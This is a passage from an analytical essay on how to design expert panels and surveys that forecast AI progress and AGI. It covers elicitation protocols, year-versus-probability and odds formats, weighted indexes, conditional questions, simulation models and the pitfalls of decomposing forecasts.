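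The organiser should make the same declaration. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. According to the same institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey project and was a partner in it. LEAP's funders include Open Philanthropy, a major supporter of effective altruism, so the Forecasting Research Institute would probably meet the panel's own broad test for ties to the movement, which includes funding.

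Such interests don't show that anybody tampered with the answers. An organiser has more influence when choosing whom to invite, what to ask and which result to put in the title. Readers can check those choices if the organiser publishes the invitation rule, the complete questionnaire and all the results, including the unremarkable ones.

If forecasts are published under panelists' names, an employee may not be free to contradict their company's forecast, and a junior researcher may not want to contradict a famous one. It is better to publish the list of members but not who gave which answer. Each member should also have a permanent code, so that the organiser can follow individuals from wave to wave and score them. On a panel of ten, written reasons can still identify people, so the organiser should edit out phrases like "in my lab".

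### From briefing to revised estimate

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson et al., 2024) describes how health agencies question experts about outcomes that trial data don't yet cover. An agency might ask cancer specialists how many patients will be alive five years after a treatment that has existed for two. The methods transfer well to AI, where evidence is also limited and decisions can't wait for more.

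The organiser first briefs the experts on the existing evidence, so that their forecasts don't suffer from missing recent news. The briefing should include evidence for both early and late dates, and it needs careful checking because experts may anchor on its numbers, meaning that they start from a figure and adjust too little. LEAP's organisers told panelists that generative AI assisted 2 per cent of American work hours, but a later version of the paper behind that figure gave a range whose midpoint was 4.1 per cent. It is not known how much the lower figure affected the experts' median forecast for 2030, which was 18 per cent.

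Panelists also need some training in probability, even if they are good at mathematics. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, by Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), recommends basic training in probability judgements for everyone who makes assessments for Europe's food safety agency. In a large survey, a few lines of instruction on the form may have to replace training. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that above 50 per cent means more likely than not, and that 0 per cent means certainty that the event will never happen. A practice question whose answer the organiser already knows is better, because panelists can check their answers against it.

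Each panelist then makes a first estimate privately, before seeing anyone else's. When the question asks for a quantity or a year, the usual advice is to ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the central one, because a person who writes down 2040 first tends to choose a narrow range around it.

The experts next explain their forecasts in writing. LEAP's experts averaged 92 words per explanation. Written reasons let the organiser catch misreadings and give other panelists more than a number to respond to, but they are also a lot of work. A participant in the 2022 tournament found most people's notes an effort to read, apparently because people had written them in a hurry.

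The organiser then shows the panel all the answers, without names, and the reasons for them. The panel can be surprised by how widely the answers vary. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would do every task, only 10 per cent said "a lot". Yet the probabilities that researchers gave for this happening within 20 years ranged from 4 to 75 per cent, even without the lowest and highest 15 per cent of answers.

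Seeing the reasons can clear up misreadings. But if experts move towards the panel's mean only out of politeness, the panel will look much better informed even though nobody has learned anything. If each expert on the divided panel moved halfway towards its mean of 33.1 per cent, the mean would stay the same, but the median would rise from 20 to 27 per cent and the interquartile range would shrink from 3 to 60 per cent to 18 to 47 per cent.

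Panelists therefore make their revised estimates in private too, and the organiser asks anyone who has moved to say which fact or argument moved them. The organiser should publish both the original and the revised estimates. Once the question closes, scoring the two sets will show whether the discussion helped.

### Delphi, IDEA, Sheffield or no contact at all

The main protocols differ in how much contact they allow between the first estimate and the last.

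| | Procedure | Guards against | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | Experts answer alone, with no discussion | Pressure from the group | Misreadings and gaps in knowledge stay in the answers |
| Delphi | Experts answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers, then answer again | Deference to senior or talkative members | Several rounds, with no chance to question one another |
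| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Experts answer alone, discuss the anonymised answers, then answer again alone | Misreadings, and some of the pressure to agree | A facilitator and a time when everyone is free |
| Sheffield framework | Experts answer alone, then agree on one set of probabilities | Differences that nobody has examined | An experienced facilitator, preferably a shared room, and the loss of the spread |

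In the Sheffield framework, if the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. This can be a good way to get one usable answer from a committee, but it is a poor way to find out how divided the members were. Versions of Delphi that continue until the panel reaches consensus have a similar fault, and the definition of consensus varies. Soares and colleagues found thresholds from 51 to 80 per cent agreement. The European food safety agency's version of Delphi avoids this fault by fixing the number of rounds and then averaging the experts' answers.

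Soares and colleagues think consensus methods may suit questions where evidence is scarce, because experts can borrow knowledge from one another. But they warn that consensus may hide differences between experts when the aim is to find out what further research is needed. Both conditions hold for AGI, so the two suggestions conflict. IDEA seems the best compromise for a panel of ten or twenty, since the experts can discuss the question and still give separate final answers. For hundreds of people, a two-round Delphi is more practical.

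The experimental evidence for having experts discuss their forecasts is disappointing so far. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters argued in writing for months and could earn money for persuading others. Few changed their minds, even among the most active. Participants later blamed slow comment threads, teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and loyalty to one's own side. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject before it came. These complaints are about one very laborious format, and an hour's call with a good facilitator might work better. Still, the tournament suggests that organisers shouldn't expect discussion to resolve a deep disagreement about AI.

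Asking experts separately is meant to avoid the politeness problem. If ten people answer alone, their errors may partly cancel out, but if they all follow the most confident speaker, they share that speaker's errors. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus can make the final range artificially narrow, though they don't rank the protocols by accuracy. Even experts who answer alone are rarely fully independent, because they read the same published forecasts. Separate answers are the cheapest to collect and suit a panel that repeats the same questions every quarter, provided the organiser has already cleared up misreadings in a pilot.

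### Asking for a year or for a probability

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI randomly assigned respondents to give either years or probabilities. Adamczewski tabulated both groups' raw answers about machines that do every task.

| Asked for the number of years | Median answer | Asked for the probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until a 10 per cent chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10 per cent |
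| Until a 50 per cent chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30 per cent |
| Until a 90 per cent chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50 per cent |

Researchers asked for the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 20 years away. Those asked for the chance at 20 years gave 30 per cent, and their median didn't reach 50 per cent until 40 years. The forms were assigned at random, so differences in the researchers' real opinions can't explain a gap that size.

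Grace and colleagues fitted curves to everyone's answers and got an even chance in 17 years from the half asked one form of the question and 34 years from the half asked the other. They gave both halves equal weight to get the published date of 2047. With only one form, the headline date would have been about 2040 or about 2057. The form also affected answers to narrower questions. For the automation of retail sales jobs, the median answer among people asked for a probability was an even chance by 2043, but about 85 per cent of people asked for a year gave an earlier year.

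Nobody knows why this happens. Perhaps people asked for a year picture the event happening, while those asked for a probability can stay sceptical without committing to a date. The summit's organisers asked for a year, the form that produces earlier forecasts. This may explain part of the gap between their figure of 2033 and some other surveys' dates, but it can't explain most of it, because the AI researchers who were asked for a year in 2023 gave a median of 2043.

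It is also unclear which form is more accurate. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, people gave values for fixed probabilities, which is like asking for a year, and in the other they gave probabilities for fixed ranges. The correlation between people's performance in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 for fixed probabilities and 0.26 for fixed ranges.

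So the format that resembles asking for a year is better at identifying consistently good forecasters. Its forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate, though, and forecasting exchange rates a few months ahead is very different from forecasting AGI. Some people also found the format confusing and gave values that fell when they should have risen.

Another drawback of asking for a year is that it seems to assume the event will happen. An expert who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will never cross the threshold cannot name a year by which it is as likely as not to have done so, so the form must accept "never" as an answer.

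It is safest to ask every panelist for both the probability by a given year and the year when the probability reaches 50 per cent, then let them resolve any contradiction. Someone who gives 30 per cent for 2046 but also names 2046 as the 50 per cent year has made a mistake that only they can correct. With hundreds of panelists, the organiser can also ask a random half for the year first and check whether the order still affects the answers.

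### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger format effect in a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X" after showing them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

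The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. The public looked more worried than the superforecasters, whose median for extinction was 1 per cent, when it answered in percentages, but almost completely unconcerned when it answered in odds.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples at once. The examples about lightning deaths and future presidents may have pulled people towards tiny numbers, and a percentage scale may pull them towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. To separate the two effects, an organiser could show one group the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003 per cent. Another group would get odds with no examples, or with more ordinary ones such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

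An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less, because many of the experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are used to converting between formats. That sounds right, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by only a thousandth of the factor seen among the public, their median for extinction would fall from 6 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent.

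The choice probably matters little for a threshold that most panelists put between 10 and 90 per cent, but it matters a great deal for catastrophes and very early dates. On the divided panel, the expert who answered 1 per cent may mean one chance in a hundred, or may mean "no" and have picked the smallest number that seemed acceptable. The difference doesn't affect the median, but it changes the result of some pooling rules.

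Readers can also misread odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because people may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. The two are easy to compare when written as about 14 in 10,000 and 20 in 10,000. Such frequencies may also be easier to grasp than decimals for probabilities below 1 per cent. An organiser who expects small probabilities can ask for a percentage and have the form also show it as chances in 100,000 for the panelist to confirm.

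The answer format also affects the probabilities people give. In a representative sample of the Dutch population, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that a visual scale from 0 to 100 per cent produced fewer answers of exactly 0, 50 and 100 than an empty box did, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. Fewer 50s would help, since some people write 50 when they mean that they have no idea. But an ordinary slider is too coarse to record 0.02 per cent, so a panel on rare events needs the box.

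### A model question

Benford and colleagues ask that every question have a true answer that somebody could determine, at least in principle. The following question is meant to meet that standard for a broad threshold. Annex A would list the occupations and their tasks, and Annex B would list the judges and their evidence.

> By 31 December 2035, will any business be able to buy or subscribe to a single AI system that can do the non-physical work of all 20 occupations in Annex A? In each occupation, the system must be able to do at least 90 per cent of that work, measured by the hours people spent on each task in 2025. It must do the work at least as well as someone who was better than nine in ten members of the occupation in 2025, and cost no more than employing that person. It counts even if nobody uses it this way. Three judges, none of whom has published a forecast of this event, will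 decide by majority vote before 31 March 2036. If they find the evidence insufficient, the answer will be no. Annex B names them, explains how we will replace any who cannot serve, and lists the evidence they will use. Allow for everything that might prevent the event, including war, regulation and a deliberate pause in AI development. (a) What is the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the judges will answer yes? Zero means certainly no, 50 means yes and no are equally likely, and 100 means certainly yes. You may use decimals. If your answer is below 1 per cent, also write it as a number of chances in 100,000 (0.2 per cent is 200 in 100,000). (b) What would your probability be if the deadline were the end of 2030, the end of 2045 or the end of 2060? (c) In what year does your probability reach 50 per cent? You may answer "never". If this does not fit your answers to (a) and (b), change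 whichever answer you trust less. (d) In up to 150 words, give your main reasons and say what evidence would change your mind. If you expect the judges to get it wrong, tell us why.

The question is long, and the annexes would make it longer. Here is a shorter one of the kind that turns up in many surveys:

> Given the recent breakthroughs in AI, how likely is it that AI will replace most workers by around 2035? Very unlikely, unlikely, likely or very likely?

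To pilot the question, the organiser could recruit five people who know the subject but won't sit on the panel, and ask each to explain what it means before answering. One would probably take "replace" to mean that companies have dismissed their staff, and another that companies could dismiss them. Someone would ask whether "most workers" meant most workers in the world, many of whom work on farms, or most office workers.

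The organiser could then describe some possible outcomes for 2035 and ask whether each one counts as reaching the threshold. In one, AI can do everything an accountant does, but the law still requires a human signature. In another, AI does 60 per cent of the work in every occupation, and nobody has lost a job. In a third, a company has built a system that could replace most workers, but keeps it for its own use. If the five people disagree about any of these cases, the panel will too.

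The organiser should also ask the experts what probability they meant by "likely". If one meant 55 per cent and another 90, the word can't be used to calculate a median or a score. "Around 2035" is also too vague, because it leaves unclear whether March 2036 counts.

The opening words, "Given the recent breakthroughs in AI", nudge people towards a higher answer. A pilot this small probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because the people affected may not notice it. The organiser should delete those words.

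The model question needs a pilot as well. People may skip the annexes, run out of patience before part (d), or give a lower probability for 2060 than for 2045. An online form can detect falling probabilities and prompt the panelist to check them. To fix the other two problems, the organiser will have to time the pilot group and cut whatever they didn't read.

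## Building a headline number from quarterly questions

Panelists who answer the model question in 2026 won't learn how well they did until early 2036. By then, governments will have made most of the decisions the forecast was supposed to inform. Organisers can score a question within months if it closes next quarter, so many use decomposition, which means replacing the large question with smaller ones and combining the answers into a headline number.

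Quick feedback can show forecasters why they were wrong, as well as by how much, so that they can correct their mistakes the next time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. For Cybench, a test of hacking skill, it was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by their written reasons, some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many had overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores.

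A good record of forecasting benchmark results is useful only if the benchmarks are related to the threshold. Even then, the organiser needs a rule for deriving the headline number from the quarterly answers.

### Weighted indexes

The forecasting site Metaculus combines questions into indexes. In *Announcing Indexes*, Hickman (2025) presents them as a way to put a number on questions that are too vague to forecast directly, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030. An index's creator picks a set of ordinary forecasting questions. Each question has a weight, based on how informative it is, and a direction, which determines whether a yes raises or lowers the index. The index runs from −100 to 100.

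Hickman describes the value as a weighted average of the questions. She gives no formula, but this one fits her description:

index = 100 × Σ wᵢdᵢ(2pᵢ − 1) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of question i, dᵢ is +1 if a yes is good news and −1 if it is bad news, and pᵢ is the forecasters' probability of a yes. The term 2pᵢ − 1 rescales the probability to run from −1 to 1, so a question at 50 per cent adds nothing. The following example is an invented index with three questions.

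| Question | Weight | Direction | Probability of yes | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a law require outside audits of AI companies? | 5 | +1 | 60% | +10 |
| Will a public body list AI safety incidents? | 3 | +1 | 30% | −12 |
| Will a leading company abandon its safety policy? | 2 | −1 | 20% | +12 |

The index stands at 10. If the audit law passes, the first question adds 50 points instead of 10 and the index rises to 50. If the deadline goes by without a law, the index falls to −50. The fall is larger than the rise because forecasters already thought the law more likely than not. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−50) = 10, the current value. The current value is therefore a forecast of where the index will end up, as Hickman explains. This calculation assumes the other two probabilities stay the same, although in practice an audit law would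 probably change them too.

The weights in the AGI Readiness Index came from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. Participants had to assume AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before. They debated and shortened the list, and then each distributed ten points among the questions. The final list had eight questions. Two tied for the most points, one about legislation on companies' safety policies, audits and transparency, and the other about a public list of safety incidents. Hickman writes that an author can base weights on a calculation or make them completely "vibes-based", and she hopes readers will disagree with the weights.

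An index value of 10 doesn't mean a 10 per cent chance of being ready. Rescaling the index to run from 0 to 100 turns that into 55, which looks more like a probability but is an average of the chances of three different events. An index of zero could mean that every question stands at 50 per cent, or that questions carrying half the weight have already resolved well and the rest badly, though a government would want to respond differently in each case.

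Another problem with the readiness index is that at least one planned question leaves out the assumption that AGI arrives in 2030. Metaculus presents the index as showing whether forecasters expect us to be prepared for AGI if it arrives that year, but the question is only whether a global treaty on sharing the benefits of AI will exist before 2 January 2030. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away will answer for a world in which few governments see any need for a treaty. To measure readiness for AGI in 2030, Metaculus would have to tell forecasters to assume that AGI is about to arrive.

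An index with fewer questions tends to move more when one of them resolves. In mid-2026 Metaculus listed indexes with 8, 21 and 40 questions. With equal weights, a question that stood at 50 per cent moves the eight-question index by 12.5 points when it resolves, and the 40-question index by 2.5.

### Scores by domain

Frontier Watch builds its Singularity Index from scores for the present state of AI, combining expert judgement with measurable signs of what the best systems can do. Caruso lists five domains that count towards the score: reasoning, the trajectory of capabilities, autonomy and self-direction, AI's ability to improve AI, and infrastructure and computing power. Reasoning has the largest weight, though he doesn't say how large. Frontier Watch also reports on two "overlays" that don't count towards the score. One covers governance and containment, the other strategic competition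 and the spread of the technology.

Suppose reasoning has a weight of 40 per cent and the other four domains have 15 per cent each. A respondent who scores the domains 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, in the order above, has an index of 0.48. With equal weights it would be 0.44.

The decision to average matters more here than the choice of weights. An AI with no autonomy and a perfect score in everything else would get 0.85. But if superintelligence requires autonomy, that AI might be nowhere near it, and the lowest score would be a better guide than the average. The domains also measure different kinds of things, since trajectory seems to describe how fast AI is improving, while reasoning describes how good it already is. If progress slowed but continued, a lower trajectory score could pull the index down even though AI had moved closer to superintelligence.

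Leaving out the overlays makes sense for a measure of distance, because a treaty that halted development wouldn't make existing systems less capable. Anyone turning the distance into a date would have to add the overlays back.

Q16 PBC scheduled the first full cycle for 1 to 31 October 2026, after a practice round in September. Nobody appears to have reported a reading from it by early December. The readings will come quarterly, but nobody can score them, so they won't provide the feedback that makes quarterly questions attractive. Frontier Watch could provide that feedback with little extra work by also asking respondents to forecast a few measurable results for the next quarter.

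### Conditional questions

To get a probability for the threshold itself, an organiser can ask how an earlier event would change it. Call the threshold T and the earlier event Q. The panelist gives three probabilities: that Q will happen, that AI will cross the threshold if Q happens, and that AI will cross it if Q doesn't happen. These combine as follows:

P(T) = P(Q)P(T|Q) + P(not Q)P(T|not Q)

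The upright bar means "given". Suppose Q is an AI system completing a month-long research project without help by the end of next year, and T is AGI by 2035. A panelist gives Q a probability of 0.4, and gives T a probability of 0.5 if Q happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. The panelist's headline number, the overall probability of T, is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.32. It rises to 0.5 if an AI system completes the project and falls to 0.2 if none does by the end of next year.

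Unlike an index, this method produces a real probability, and the panelist has said in advance how much each outcome should count. It also exposes contradictions. A panelist who gives these three answers but puts the overall chance of AGI at 60 per cent has made a mistake, because the overall figure has to lie between 20 and 50 per cent.

The quarterly feedback covers only part of the forecast. When Q closes, the organiser can score the 0.4 probability given to Q, but the 0.5 forecast conditional on Q can't be scored until 2035, and then only if Q happened. Panelists who said that Q would raise their forecast to 50 per cent may also find Q less impressive than they expected once it happens, and not raise their forecast that far. The organiser can ask them for a fresh forecast and publish it alongside the one implied by their earlier answers.

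### Which questions are worth asking

A question is informative if its answer could change the forecast a lot and both answers are reasonably likely. The earlier calculation for separating individual uncertainty from disagreement also works here, with the two outcomes of Q in place of two experts. The panelist's total uncertainty about AGI is 0.32 × 0.68, or 0.218. The average squared change in the forecast is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.32)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.32)², or 0.022. Learning the answer to Q should therefore remove about 10 per cent of the uncertainty.

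A much more dramatic event might have a probability of only 1 per cent but raise the same panelist's forecast from 32 to 95 per cent if it happened. By the same calculation, it is worth less than 2 per cent, because it will almost certainly not happen and the panelist will learn very little if it doesn't.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute used a measure of this kind to find good questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 specialists in AI and existential risk, for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that would change their estimate of the risk. The researchers turned these into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters gave a probability for each event and said how each outcome would affect their view.

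The researchers then compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to close by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. This is a good reason to interview experts before writing questions. Platform users choose questions that interest them, and these may not help forecast a larger outcome. For example, learning the result of a famous bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test would be expected to reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by less than 0.3 per cent.

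But even the best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffective response to them, was worth only 6.3 per cent, so a panel that asked it would still have almost all of its uncertainty when the question closed. The measurements are also rough. They come from eight people, some of whose answers took less than a minute. They record how much those people expected to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions start closing in 2030.

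Experts and superforecasters also seemed to value different questions. The superforecasters wanted to know whether AI had done concrete harm, such as stopping at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in an election. The experts cared more about advanced capabilities and whether developers had aligned AI with human aims. If an organiser lets one group choose all the questions, the other group may have no reason to follow the headline number.

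### The METR pilot

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions on a subject closer to AI capabilities. They asked eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that "effective compute" would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If developers double their computing power and halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute grows fourfold.

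The participants gave a probability outright, and then again on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month.

| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| AI outperforms researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 points |

METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but that is true only if AI succeeds. Suppose both groups gave success a 30 per cent chance, and treat each median as one person's answer. By the formula for conditional questions, a failure would leave the superforecasters' probability at about 4 per cent and the experts' at about 20. The gap would be 16 points, wider than at the start. When two groups agree on how likely an event is, and one outcome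 would narrow the gap between their forecasts, the other outcome must widen it. Medians don't follow the formula exactly, and the groups may not have agreed on the chance of success, but a panel needs to ask about both outcomes before it calls a question decisive.

The experts' median rose only from 20 to 20.5 per cent, perhaps because they already expected AI to succeed at the projects and so would learn little from its success. Another assumption was that AI scored higher than people on RE-Bench. Neither group thought this would be very informative, because many of them already expected models to reach the top of the benchmark by 2027.

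Under every assumption, experts and superforecasters disagreed about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for all four, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised their probabilities but did not close the gap. Their written reasons help explain why. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they doubted that even AGI could overcome physical obstacles so quickly.

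The survey had 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so a larger survey could easily produce different numbers. METR describes the numbers as only suggestive. The most useful result is probably that the two groups disagreed more about the effects of fast AI progress than about whether it would happen.

### Simulation models

An organiser who kept adding conditional questions and recorded how each answer affected the others would end up with a simulation model. The modeller gives each uncertain input a range of values, then runs the model many times with values picked at random from those ranges. The share of runs in which AI crosses the threshold by 2030 is the model's probability for that date.

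*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes several of these, starting with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. That report estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain and arrived at a median of 2050 for AGI. Later models by Tom Davidson and by Epoch AI added a feedback loop, in which research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, bringing the remaining tasks within reach sooner. They split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20 per cent of them to automating all of them.

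The AI Futures Project's own model has a similar loop. Its inputs include the supply of computing power and human researchers, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run. A simplified version for the Automated Coder, the project's programming threshold, uses only three numbers. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so the threshold falls in May 2028.

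This kind of model suits a quarterly panel well, because the panel can estimate the current speedup every quarter. That estimate also deserves more attention than any other input, because a seemingly modest disagreement about how useful AI is to programmers today can move the forecast by two years. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the excess over 1 would have to grow from 0.04 to 19. That would take almost nine doublings and move the date to spring 2030.

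Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone must have sped progress up by 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of their full model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 per cent.

They responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched METR's figure, which works like a small-scale conditional question. Those runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

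The February date deserves some caution, because runs so unlikely under the model must have unusual inputs, and the surprise may mean that the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusions. METR's figure was also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### Combining the steps or the experts first

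When several experts each answer several small questions, the organiser has to combine the answers both across experts and across questions, and the order can change the headline number. Suppose AI must pass two steps to cross a threshold. Three experts each give a probability for the first step, and a probability for the second if the first has happened.

| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Both steps |
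|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Expert C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Multiplying each panellist's answers and then taking the median of the three products gives 9 per cent, while taking the median for each step and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, from the same answers. The second figure is higher because A and B agree that the threshold is unlikely to be reached but disagree about which step is the obstacle, so neither step's median reflects the low estimate for that step.

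Using means doesn't solve the problem. The mean of the three products is 0.143, while the product of the two means is 0.25. The difference is the covariance, which measures whether experts who give high answers for one step also give high answers for the other:

mean of xy = (mean of x)(mean of y) + covariance of x and y

In the table, the covariance is −0.107. If the experts had instead answered (0.9, 0.9), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the covariance would be +0.107 and the mean of the products would be 0.357. Multiplying the step averages therefore gives a figure that is too high when the covariance is negative and too low when it is positive.

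Medians cause the same problem in an index that only adds. Suppose three respondents score two equally weighted domains (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1). Their personal averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so the median average is 0.5. But the median for each domain is 0.1, so an index built from domain medians would be 0.1. Caruso's description of the Singularity Index doesn't specify whether Frontier Watch takes medians before or after combining the domains.

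It is usually better to work out each expert's final figure before pooling. The result then rests on views that somebody actually holds, and the organiser can see how far the final figures differ. McCaslin and colleagues did this, calculating how informative a question was for each person before averaging. The exception is a panel of specialists. If chip engineers know about one step and economists about another, it makes sense to combine the engineers' answers on chips with the economists' answers on the economy, because neither group's final figure would be very reliable.

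### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of steps as if they were independent can make reaching a threshold look far too unlikely. Suppose an organiser lists five necessary steps and a panelist, considering each separately, gives each one a 70 per cent chance. The product is 17 per cent. But most advances in AI depend on the same computing power and the same researchers, so success at one step makes success at the others more likely. If the first step has a 70 per cent chance and each later one has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is 46 per cent. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a short review of the research, cites several critics who argue that multiplying steps reliably underestimates the chance of an event.

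Asking about each step "given that all the earlier ones have happened" corrects the formula, but this condition is hard to imagine. By the fifth step, the panelist has to picture a world in which four uncertain things have all happened, and may still answer based on today's world.

A list of steps can also leave out a route to the threshold, which makes the headline number too low. Suppose the listed route needs two steps with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 30 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will cross the threshold some other way when that route fails, the true figure is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 per cent. An organiser can look for missing routes by asking panelists, for each step, whether AI could cross the threshold without it, and by adding "some other way" as a separate question.

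Questions also stop moving the index once their answers are known. When the audit law in the invented index has passed, half of the weight is fixed at its maximum, so the index can't fall below zero however badly the other questions turn out. A question whose answer everyone expects has nearly the same effect before it closes, as RE-Bench did in the METR pilot. The organiser will eventually have to replace such questions, and needs a rule for doing so that keeps new index values comparable with old ones.

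Changing the weights afterwards is more tempting and does more damage. In the invented index, swapping the weights of the audit law and the abandoned safety policy raises the value from 10 to 22, even though no forecast has changed. The organiser might have a good reason for the swap, but readers would see a rise in readiness. Adding a question has a similar effect, and Metaculus launched its readiness index with the treaty question still to be added.

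Published measures of AI capability can change in the same way. Globaia, which charts the scores of leading models, notes that Epoch AI recalculates its whole capability index as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores can shift by a few points. Globaia used a different index until November 2026, but dropped it after a new version re-scored only the newest models. A panel question that depends on an index should therefore specify the version and the day the organiser will read it.

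### Does decomposition make forecasts more accurate?

In an early experiment, reported in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly gave 151 people either a direct question or a version broken into parts. People given the parts made better estimates, especially on subjects they knew little about.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the benefit of decomposition depends heavily on the question. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities, again either directly or in parts. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, the typical direct guess was wrong by a factor of 93, and the typical decomposed guess by a factor of less than 2. Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six very large numbers but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. The typical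 error for yearly immigration from Argentina grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

Their explanation is that decomposition works when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high. The chance of AGI by 2035 is certainly hard to estimate, but it is much less clear that the chance of automating AI research is any easier. An expert who is too optimistic about one step will probably be too optimistic about the next. So the conditions that made decomposition work for car accidents may well not hold for AI.

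These experiments were also about quantities rather than probabilities. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what a panel does. In April 2019, 96 people estimated the probability of three events in the next 30 days, one of which was Theresa May calling an election. They also estimated the decision maker's chance of success, and how high that chance would have to be before the person acted. Most of the formulas that recombined these answers scored better than the direct forecasts, particularly on the harder questions. With only three events, though, a formula could have done well by luck.

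In the same experiment, nearly 64 per cent of participants gave direct and decomposed answers that contradicted each other at least once. For example, a participant might give a low probability that someone would act, then rate the chances of success as good enough for that person to do so. Answering the direct question a second time fixed few of the contradictions. An online form that checks for falling probabilities could also check for these contradictions.

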